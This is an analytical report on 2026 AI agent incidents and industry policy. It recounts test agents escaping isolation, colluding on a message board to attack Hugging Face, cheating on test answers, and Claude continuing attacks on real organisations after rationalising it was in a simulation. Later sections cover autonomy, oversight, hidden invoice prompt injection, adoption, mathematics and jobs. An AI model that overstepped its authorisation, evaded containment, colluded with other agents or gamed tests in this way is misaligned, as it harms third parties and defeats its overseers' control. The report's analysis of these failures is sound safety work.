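In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran with reduced safeguards, in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents got around these controls and set up a message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The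 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

The agents were looking for answers to their test. Many of them had already found the right answers by cheating before they attacked Hugging Face, but they believed the test would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

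Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and found three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. In the first three, Claude was taking part in hacking exercises against fictional targets and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude obtained several hundred rows of real data from a database. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact at first had not noticed anything.

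Agents from Meta and Google also reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026. Amodei has described the incidents at other companies as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The state says that in some of these cases agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing health information.

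### What the companies learned

Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that lets a model run as an agent.) This explains well how Claude reached the internet, since access was already open and the exercise told it to attack something. Anthropic thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

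But a faulty test doesn't explain why Claude kept going. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An agent assigned to attack a test system should stop when it finds that the system is real, even if someone else's mistake led it there.

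A newer research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic sees this as a reason for cautious optimism. The evidence is thin, because the three models faced different situations and the newer one had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a company's application before it stopped.

OpenAI puts more of the blame on training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training rewarded some of this behaviour. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Microsoft addresses this problem in its draft code by telling models to abandon a task they can't finish within the rules.

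OpenAI also believes that the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of their training to work in teams. This is a commercial problem because customers want agents that can divide up a job. Four months before the attack, Anthropic (2026) warned in its reply to the NIST consultation that an agent taken over by an attacker could persuade others to misbehave. OpenAI's agents persuaded each other to misbehave without an attacker's involvement. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

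OpenAI has also increased its use of AI to monitor other models, and its new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in remarks reported by TheWrap that in about August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

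More monitoring would not necessarily have been enough, because at least part of the failure was that warnings did not reach the right people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. By OpenAI's account, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system, testing resumed, and within days the agents had rebuilt their message board. OpenAI's security alerts led it to the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

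In September, Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. In its July account, Anthropic had stressed how different its own incidents were from that attack. Both positions are reasonable, but Amodei's advice is more useful for preventing the next incident. A company that blames only its test environment will respond by strengthening containment, which may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents got through the containment around them.

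### How much autonomy to sell

Anthropic told NIST that if a person has to approve every action, much of the benefit of an agent disappears and the person "might as well do the task directly". It would prefer to give agents considerable independence inside firm boundaries. It divides an agent into the model, its tools, the harness and the environment it runs in, and emphasizes the harness and environment most because they limit the damage when a model fails. This design is sensible, but it depends on the boundaries being in place. Anthropic sent its advice in March, and the earliest of its own incidents took place in April, in an environment that was open by mistake.

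The companies have been more careful about letting agents handle money than about letting them write code. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the system to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. Anthropic first released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to about a thousand subscribers and blocked it from financial websites at launch.

Google took a different approach in September 2025 with a payments protocol for agents. A customer signs a digital mandate specifying what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the agent can then pay while the customer is away. Anthropic suggests a similar limit when it says that an agent that makes payments does not necessarily need to be able to pay just anyone.

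For the invoice, the company could allow payments only to existing suppliers, at bank accounts it has already checked, up to a fixed sum. The payment system would then reject the new bank account in the hidden line, even if the agent tried to pay it. Several respondents to NIST, including the Frontier Model Forum, want fixed rules like these, enforced outside the model. They have good reason, since Wallsten and Oh Lam report that some filings cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time.

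Microsoft is the most willing to sell AI systems with less autonomy. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek can't enforce limits on autonomy in the models they release as open weights.

### When a person must approve

Most of the companies want people to approve important actions, but they define "important" differently. OpenAI's early rules for ChatGPT agent named types of action, such as purchases. Anthropic looks more at whether the action is reversible, and its examples include deleting a database or writing to a large mailing list. Business software companies that replied to NIST, such as ServiceNow and Intuit, wanted oversight to increase with the stakes. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract with no human checkpoint.

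An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and people who are asked to approve each one can get used to clicking "yes" without checking. Anthropic would rather have the agent present a short plan before it starts, ask when it is unsure, and warn the user before it does something irreversible. On the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of its turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones. This suggests that it can sometimes recognize when it needs help, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments.

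Anthropic also found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval about twice as often as new users, but interrupt it more often. It concludes that users have shifted from approving actions to interrupting them, without reducing oversight. This is plausible for programming, where a user can watch the agent work and reverse a bad change. Relying on interruption is poorly suited to payments, because the money may be gone by the time someone steps in. An office used to coding agents could easily require approval for too few payments.

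### Who answers for an agent's acts

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposes that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. The paper divides responsibility among the model's developer, the business that deploys it, and the user. OpenAI was all three in the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to see who else could be responsible for the agents.

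California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that its testing created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a weak defence because other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's testing any safer, though the complaint about the choice of defendant may be fair. OpenAI also can't argue that its agents caused the harm autonomously, because a California law in force since January 2026 bars that defence in civil cases.

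California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the penalties probably matter less than the order California wants, which would require OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its tests.

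Responsibility is less clear when a customer's agent does harm while staying within its permissions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with no access to personnel records that works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. US government guidance defines a security incident partly by whether someone acted "without lawful authority", so this case might not count. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definition doesn't fit agents. A company that records only incidents meeting the definition might never record this one, and nobody could learn from it.

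On the open internet, a victim also has to find out whose agent it was. Many respondents to NIST wanted agents to carry identities that others can verify. Anthropic agrees that developers should identify their agents, but fears that the companies that run internet infrastructure will use the labels to block agents or charge them tolls, which would give developers a reason to hide their agents' identities. Anthropic has an interest in free access for Claude, but developers would still have that reason to hide them. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that the company whose identity system becomes the standard could gain a lasting advantage over competitors.

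Identification would not settle who pays. If an agent sends $8,000 to a fraudster because of a hidden line in an invoice, the customer can blame the developer for a weakness the whole industry knows about. The developer can answer that the customer gave the agent access to the bank account without limiting whom it could pay.

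## Gradual adoption or sudden breakthroughs

People who expect AI to change society gradually think most of its effects will have to wait until organisations have prepared to use it. Before a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, for example, it has to set spending limits, check suppliers' bank accounts and agree who bears the loss if something goes wrong. Others think AI could change society suddenly once it is capable enough, even if most organisations have hardly started to use it. Several frontier developers expect gradual change in some parts of life and think sudden change is possible in others.

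### The two claims

According to the diffusion claim, AI changes society only as people and organisations adopt it, and trust, law, reorganisation and slow physical processes limit how fast they can do so. The size of the effect then depends on how many people use AI and how much it does for each of them. For example, if a program halves the time a firm spends on bookkeeping but only 10% of firms use it, it saves about 5% of all bookkeeping time.

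The threshold claim is that once AI can do certain things, a few users can change everyone's situation. The outcome then depends on the best AI that anyone with a motive can get. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people the ability to shut down a power grid, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), even if no power company has ever used AI.

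Cyberattacks fit the threshold claim best, because the things that slow adoption mostly slow people who follow rules. A hospital needs evidence, legal advice and staff training before it uses AI to read X-rays, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital without any of these. The hospital's defences, however, still depend on adoption. If a model finds a flaw in software that 5,000 hospitals use, and 95% install the fix within a month, attackers can still get into the other 250.

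Biological weapons are a less clear case because attackers have to grow and handle pathogens in a laboratory, and physical processes slow them too. Automated AI research could pass a threshold inside a single company, but most of its results would still have to spread before they changed much outside it.

### Where the companies stand

Amodei makes the threshold claim about security. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview caused worldwide disruption even though Anthropic had given only a limited group of organisations access to it. In his June essay, he comes close to making the diffusion claim about medicine. He worries more that regulators will slow drugs and other technologies that AI helps to develop than that they will miss dangers. He thinks AI could produce so many new treatments that it would "simply jam or overload" the approval system.

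If he is right about both, AI will cause some of its harm years before it delivers most of its benefits, because a model could help attackers immediately, while the drugs it designed would still need approval.

OpenAI instead distinguishes today's AI, which it treats as a normal technology that society can absorb, from future superintelligence, which might arrive too fast for that. Hassabis claims that AI will move at ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution. That would be very fast diffusion rather than a sudden breakthrough, since a change that once took a century would still take ten years. Meta's Wang comes closest to a pure threshold view, because he expects AI that can help prove the Riemann Hypothesis to later surpass people in every field.

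At Microsoft, Smith expects adoption to take decades, while Suleyman expects AI to match people at most professional tasks by August 2027. Both could be right if most organisations take many years to use what AI can already do. Mistral's business depends on gradual adoption, with organisations patiently adapting models to their own work, and Chen of DeepSeek allowed up to 20 years for AI to take over the rest of human work. Musk's forecasts leave much less room for slow adoption, since he expects AI to be smarter than all people together by about 2030.

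### What limits even very capable AI

*Machines of Loving Grace* contains Amodei's fullest account of why powerful AI would not change everything at once. Amodei rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, because "intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it just as implausible that AI smarter than people would add very little. He lists five things that could hold it back:

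- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
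- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information.

He suggests that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. A simple formula shows how these returns can shrink. Suppose output Y depends on intellectual work I and physical work P, and neither is much use without the other:

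Y = 2IP / (I + P)

When intelligence (I) and P are both 1, output is 1. Raising I to 10 raises output only to about 1.8, and output can't exceed 2 however high I goes while P stays at 1.

Amodei expects P to rise as well, because AI could design better robots, find laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or help governments improve clinical trials. He therefore thinks the limits will be strict at first and loosen over time, except for those set by physical laws.

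Amodei's optimism about biology rests on his estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Scientists also often miss them for years. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI systems could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

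This is a good argument that biology is short of ideas as well as experiments. But the same people may keep making discoveries partly because success brings them money and the best students. CRISPR's usefulness is also much more obvious in hindsight, and nobody knows how many comparable techniques remain to be found. The argument is stronger for laboratory tools than for cures, because researchers can start using a new microscope within months, while a drug has to go through trials.

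Amodei is less confident about economies than about biology, because more of the obstacles are human. Corruption can waste the benefits of growth, and people may refuse treatments they distrust. He still guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. In what he calls a "dream scenario", developing economies would grow 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian countries sustained in the late twentieth century. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's income per person would rise from about $2,000 to $12,400 in ten years.

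### The strongest outside case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept many of the same limits but expect them to last much longer. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses "normal" for technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. People then start to use the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and habits adapt to what the products make possible. A better model directly speeds up only the invention stage, and tests of models don't show whether the products are useful.

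Factories adapted slowly to electricity. Owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little, because belts and shafts still carried the power to every machine. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This took about 40 years from the first power stations, partly because it required new buildings and retrained workers.

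Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious about the next tool, even if it is much better.

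Narayanan and Kapoor think recursive self-improvement would not remove these obstacles, because a model can't gain a hospital's trust by improving its own design. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. As "should be" indicates, this is partly a proposal. If a bank dropped human review to save money and its rivals followed, adoption could be much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They are relying on laws and liability to prevent that.

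In his January essay, Amodei agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but he expects start-ups to help them or, if that fails, to replace them. This is plausible in software, where a small firm can quickly win customers from a large one, but much less plausible for hospitals and courts, which start-ups can't simply replace.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. One important difference is that AI can help with its own adoption. An agent can rewrite a company's old software and teach its staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. The agent still can't give itself legal authority or insurance, so adoption would speed up unevenly.

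The case for slow change is weakest for attacks that use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a general model safe against misuse, so they would put most of the defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and programs that find software flaws. They also expect AI to help defenders. But institutions have to adopt these defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that adoption is slow. If they are right, a sudden rise in attackers' abilities is more worrying.

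### What the adoption figures show

The best broad measure of AI adoption in the United States is a regular Census Bureau survey of whether firms have recently used AI. The share that had used it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026).

Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts join. The standard formula for such a curve is

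A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where A is the share of firms using the technology, t is time in years, m is the time when half of them use it, and k sets the speed. A rise from 18% to 22% in eight months gives a k of about 0.38. If AI stayed on that curve, half of American firms would use it a little over three years after the 22% reading, and 80% after about seven. This is a rough projection from two rounded numbers, but it is much closer to a decade than to the 12 to 18 months in which Suleyman expects AI to match people at most office tasks.

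The survey understates how many people work with AI because it counts a two-person plumbing business and a bank with 100,000 staff as one firm each. It can also overstate adoption, because a firm counts as a user if one employee drafts an email with a chatbot. The question's wording also affects the results. An earlier version asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about half as many firms said yes.

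Large companies are moving faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures come from managers, who could easily have trouble separating AI's effect on profit from other changes that year. The figures are still what the diffusion view predicts when companies have bought the technology but not yet reorganised around it.

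Software should be the easiest place for AI to get past these limits, because programmers adopted it early and their products are digital. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

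At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding. Some of the extra work may have gone into better software, which a count of releases would miss. But if the software were much better, more people would probably have downloaded it. It seems more likely that other steps, such as review and deciding what to build, held up releases, and that users had no more time than before to try new programs.

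So far, these figures support the diffusion claim about ordinary economic use. They provide almost no evidence for or against the threshold claim, because one very capable attacker would barely change an average across thousands of firms.

### What the mathematics results show

Mathematics had the most dramatic breakthroughs of 2026. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. By late November AI had helped settle at least one, and probably two, of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had put the chance of another of these problems being solved by the end of the year at 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that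 an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

People outside the companies have checked some of these results much more thoroughly than others. Many come with code in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. But a proof can pass this check and still be worthless, for instance if its author replaced the problem with an easier one without saying so. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, recommends further tests when AI wrote the code.

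The Riemann proof passed them all. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed four things:

1. The version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, is correct.
2. The 17 million lines of code compile without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The code proves exactly that version of the hypothesis, according to two separate comparison tools.
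4. Several independent programs accept every step. Two of these programs come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published a record of his checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checked proof covers a more general version of the hypothesis, though not the broadest. The other results have had less scrutiny.

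| Result | Announced in 2026 | Outside checks reported by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations for fluids (OpenAI) | 8 September | Mathematicians believe the proof is correct, but the Lean code doesn't match the written paper |
| 722 papers (OpenAI) | October | About 45% came with Lean code, which nobody had systematically tested by 12 November; OpenAI's authors retracted three papers without code |
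| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Experts have the model's output to study |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Verified by the Lean and Mathlib communities, and separately at MIT |
| A stronger Navier–Stokes result (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | None; the authors have not released a calculation the proof needs |

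The mismatch in OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes result probably doesn't invalidate it. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team found the mismatch, thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked the newer Navier–Stokes claim.

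People also contributed more to some of these proofs than the headlines suggest. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. Alessandro Maria Masullo had independently written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and mathematicians are still reading it. If his proof is correct, AI reached this result at about the same time as a person.

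The results are still strong evidence that AI can improve very suddenly, since most informed people did not expect them this year. They are weaker evidence that such improvements quickly change society. Mathematicians had long assumed the Riemann Hypothesis was true and based many published results on it, so the proof makes those results secure without changing how anyone uses them. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* calls the Navier–Stokes problem "important but useless", because engineers already use the equations successfully.

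Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the problem, thinks deeper insight into the fluid equations could eventually lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. But in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said in September that they had learned very little from OpenAI's 166-page paper. Alpöge doesn't fully understand his own proof either. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he concedes that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

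Volunteers verified the Riemann proof in about a day because computers did most of the checking. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider awarding the prize. Amodei and Narayanan both predict something close to this, where one step takes almost no time and the steps that need people take as long as ever.

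Mathematics, though, has changed quickly, in the way the threshold claim describes. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes and overtook Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were working on closely related problems, even though Buckmaster was using AI too. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. If a company can overtake anyone who shares a promising idea, mathematicians have a reason to keep their ideas secret, whether or not they use AI.

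This community is small and its work is unusually easy to check, so its experience may not generalise. Other fields could have the same experience if a few companies became able to do those fields' most valued work on demand, but most jobs involve customers, equipment and colleagues as well as hard problems.

### What the companies predict about jobs

Jobs are the most important test of the two claims because AI can affect them both gradually and suddenly. A firm usually has to reorganise before it can replace staff, which takes time. But it can stop hiring beginners almost immediately if it expects AI to do their work.

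Amodei made the best-known forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay, where he explained that he had extended the range to five years because adoption would be slow, and that he expected AI to be able to do most or all jobs well before then. In June he wrote more cautiously of "a decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and lasting job loss despite efforts to prevent it, and gave no percentage or date.

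Altman has usually been vaguer about numbers and more relaxed about the outcome. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he said that some kinds of work, such as customer support, would be "totally, totally gone". He has long argued that people will find new things to do, as they did after earlier technologies.

Suleyman's February 2026 forecast was the most specific because he named occupations. He predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer. Many people misread this as a prediction that these workers would lose their jobs.

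Suppose AI takes over 60% of the work at an accountancy firm with ten staff. The firm needs only four people if it has the same amount of business as before, but all ten if lower prices bring in two and a half times as much. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei made the related point that when AI does 90% of a job, the person doing the remaining 10% can become much more productive. He expected this effect to end eventually, once AI became better and cheaper at nearly everything.

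A customer support centre has less room to grow, because people don't complain more just because complaining is easy. Altman's example is therefore good, but it doesn't tell us much about accountants.

### What the labour studies can show

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have the most worrying evidence so far. They track employment month by month using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, instead of relying on surveys. They sort occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations with others. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), they found that employment of these young workers had fallen 13% relative to the others since late 2022. In their update a year later, the gap was 19%, though they found no widespread displacement of workers.

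Their method rules out some other explanations. If a company cuts jobs across all roles because it has lost a big customer, its young programmers and young receptionists are equally affected, so comparing workers within the firm removes the effect. The comparison can't remove a shock that hits young programmers in particular. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Beginners in software could have suffered most from the correction even without ChatGPT. That explanation gets weaker if the gap keeps growing years later, as it has so far.

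The 19% is also a comparison between groups, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If each group started with 100 workers, a 19% gap could mean that the exposed group fell to 81 while the other stayed at 100, or that the exposed group stayed at 100 while the other grew to about 123. Payroll records don't show whether the missing workers are unemployed, studying or working in another occupation.

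Figures on recent graduates have a similar problem. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recent American graduates have had a higher unemployment rate than workers in general since before ChatGPT's release. AI may have widened this gap, but something else must have started it. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare graduates who were alike except in how much AI affected the jobs they had trained for.

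Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much less effect in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. AI users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. The records showed almost no effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above about 2%.

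This study gives better evidence than the American one of what happened to workers who used AI, because it measures use directly instead of inferring it from occupation. But it covers chatbots up to 2024, before most firms had access to capable agents. A study of people who already have jobs can also easily miss people who were never hired. The two findings are compatible if firms kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners.

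Neither study supports the fastest forecasts. If the American gap kept widening by six percentage points a year, it would reach 50% around late 2031, after Amodei's deadline of May 2030, and only in the most exposed occupations, whereas his forecast covered entry-level white-collar jobs in general. This linear projection could be badly wrong, because agents have improved much faster than chatbots did and firms may be about to reorganise. The evidence does suggest that he was right to worry first about entry-level work.

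The companies' plans allow for both slow and fast change. In *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (October 2025), Anthropic grouped policy ideas by how severe the disruption might be. It considered retraining grants worthwhile in nearly every scenario, special help for displaced workers in a moderate one, and a national fund with a stake in AI in the fastest. OpenAI promised in September 2025 to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030, a plan that suits gradual change. Its *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) went further and suggested a public wealth fund and a safety net that expands automatically when job-loss measures pass a set level.

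An automatic safety net is a sensible response to uncertainty about the speed of change, because legislators can agree on it before they agree on a forecast. But its trigger would have to include hiring as well as layoffs. If firms mostly respond to AI by not hiring beginners, layoffs could stay normal while young people's prospects got much worse.

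## What the companies ask governments to do

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its national AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that gathered the replies, published 10,068 of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent replies in a single month. President Trump had said he wanted to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and the companies presented their requests as ways of doing that.

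### The requests of March 2025

The table compares the submissions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with the main requests in Meta's submission, as summarised in PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. For Microsoft, it uses the priorities in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), which came out two months before the submissions.

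| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of models | Government capacity to test any powerful model; compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary tests, with rewards for taking part | Voluntary tests by a developer's own government, which other countries would accept | Not a main request of either |
| Export controls | Tighter, including on H20 chips and some model weights | Strict for China; no caps on computing power for friendly countries | Lighter burdens on American cloud companies | Meta: none on open models. Microsoft: promote American exports |
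| Energy | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | More power lines and pipelines; zones with fast permits | Reform of permits and power lines | Microsoft: investment in AI infrastructure |
| Copyright | No request | Protect training on copyrighted work as fair use | Keep fair use and similar exceptions | Meta: an executive order calling training on public data fair use |
| Preemption (federal law overriding state law) | No request | For companies that join the voluntary scheme | For state laws on frontier models | Meta: regards state rules as harmful |
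| Open weights | Export controls on some weights | Support open and closed models | No request | Meta: no limits, and more federal use of open models |
| Help for workers | Better data on AI's effects; a study of the tax base | Training, including for electricians and builders | AI skills in schools; retraining | Microsoft: national skills programmes |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that federal agencies should use far more AI. Anthropic proposed that the government identify every task in which its staff process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. That would cover most federal office work and make the government a major customer for AI companies.

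They also agreed that the government should be able to test frontier models, but disagreed about what should follow. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious. Anthropic wanted officials to have expert staff and classified computers so that they could gather evidence before deciding whether to make tests compulsory. This order is sensible, but a developer with something to hide could decline the voluntary tests meant to produce that evidence.

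Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed that companies voluntarily work with federal testers in return for easier access to government contracts, liability protection and freedom from state rules on the security of frontier models. He admitted in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress. State rules would apply only to companies that stayed out, which is a strong incentive to join a scheme he called "purely voluntary". He didn't say what would happen if a model did badly in a test. As he described it, a company could learn that its model helps people build weapons, release it anyway and keep its protection.

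Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) proposed that each developer work with its "home government" on tests and that other countries accept the results. Developers would then not have to repeat the same test in each country. But countries such as France would have to trust American officials' judgement of American models at a time when those officials wanted the models to be dominant worldwide.

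The companies differed most over chips. Anthropic wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip introduced in 2024 for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than the best chips at the first stage of training but very good at generating text. That makes it useful for reinforcement learning, an increasingly common training method in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Anthropic also worried that some countries could buy up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without a review. Ten front companies that each ordered just under the limit could together get nearly 17,000.

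Google thought the existing rules put disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. Platformer quoted Meta's warning that export controls on open models would let companies such as DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". Platformer added that Meta had not mentioned researchers who used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

On copyright, Lehane argued that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones lost fair use, which lets people use protected work without permission for some purposes. That seems too strong, because American companies could pay for licences, though these would be very expensive. The argument would also justify dropping almost any rule that Chinese companies ignore. Meyer (2025) made much the same observation in his headline, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it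 should escape copyright rules*.

### Which requests depend on a date

Anthropic wrote in its submission that very capable AI could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. OpenAI and Google gave no date in theirs. Google referred to progress towards AGI, and Lehane wrote that American AI "approaches artificial general intelligence". He mentioned 2030 in the same sentence, but as the year by which he thought China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America. Microsoft's essay was about what four years of good policy could do for the next quarter of a century. Meta's main requests, on open models and copyright, do not depend on when AGI arrives.

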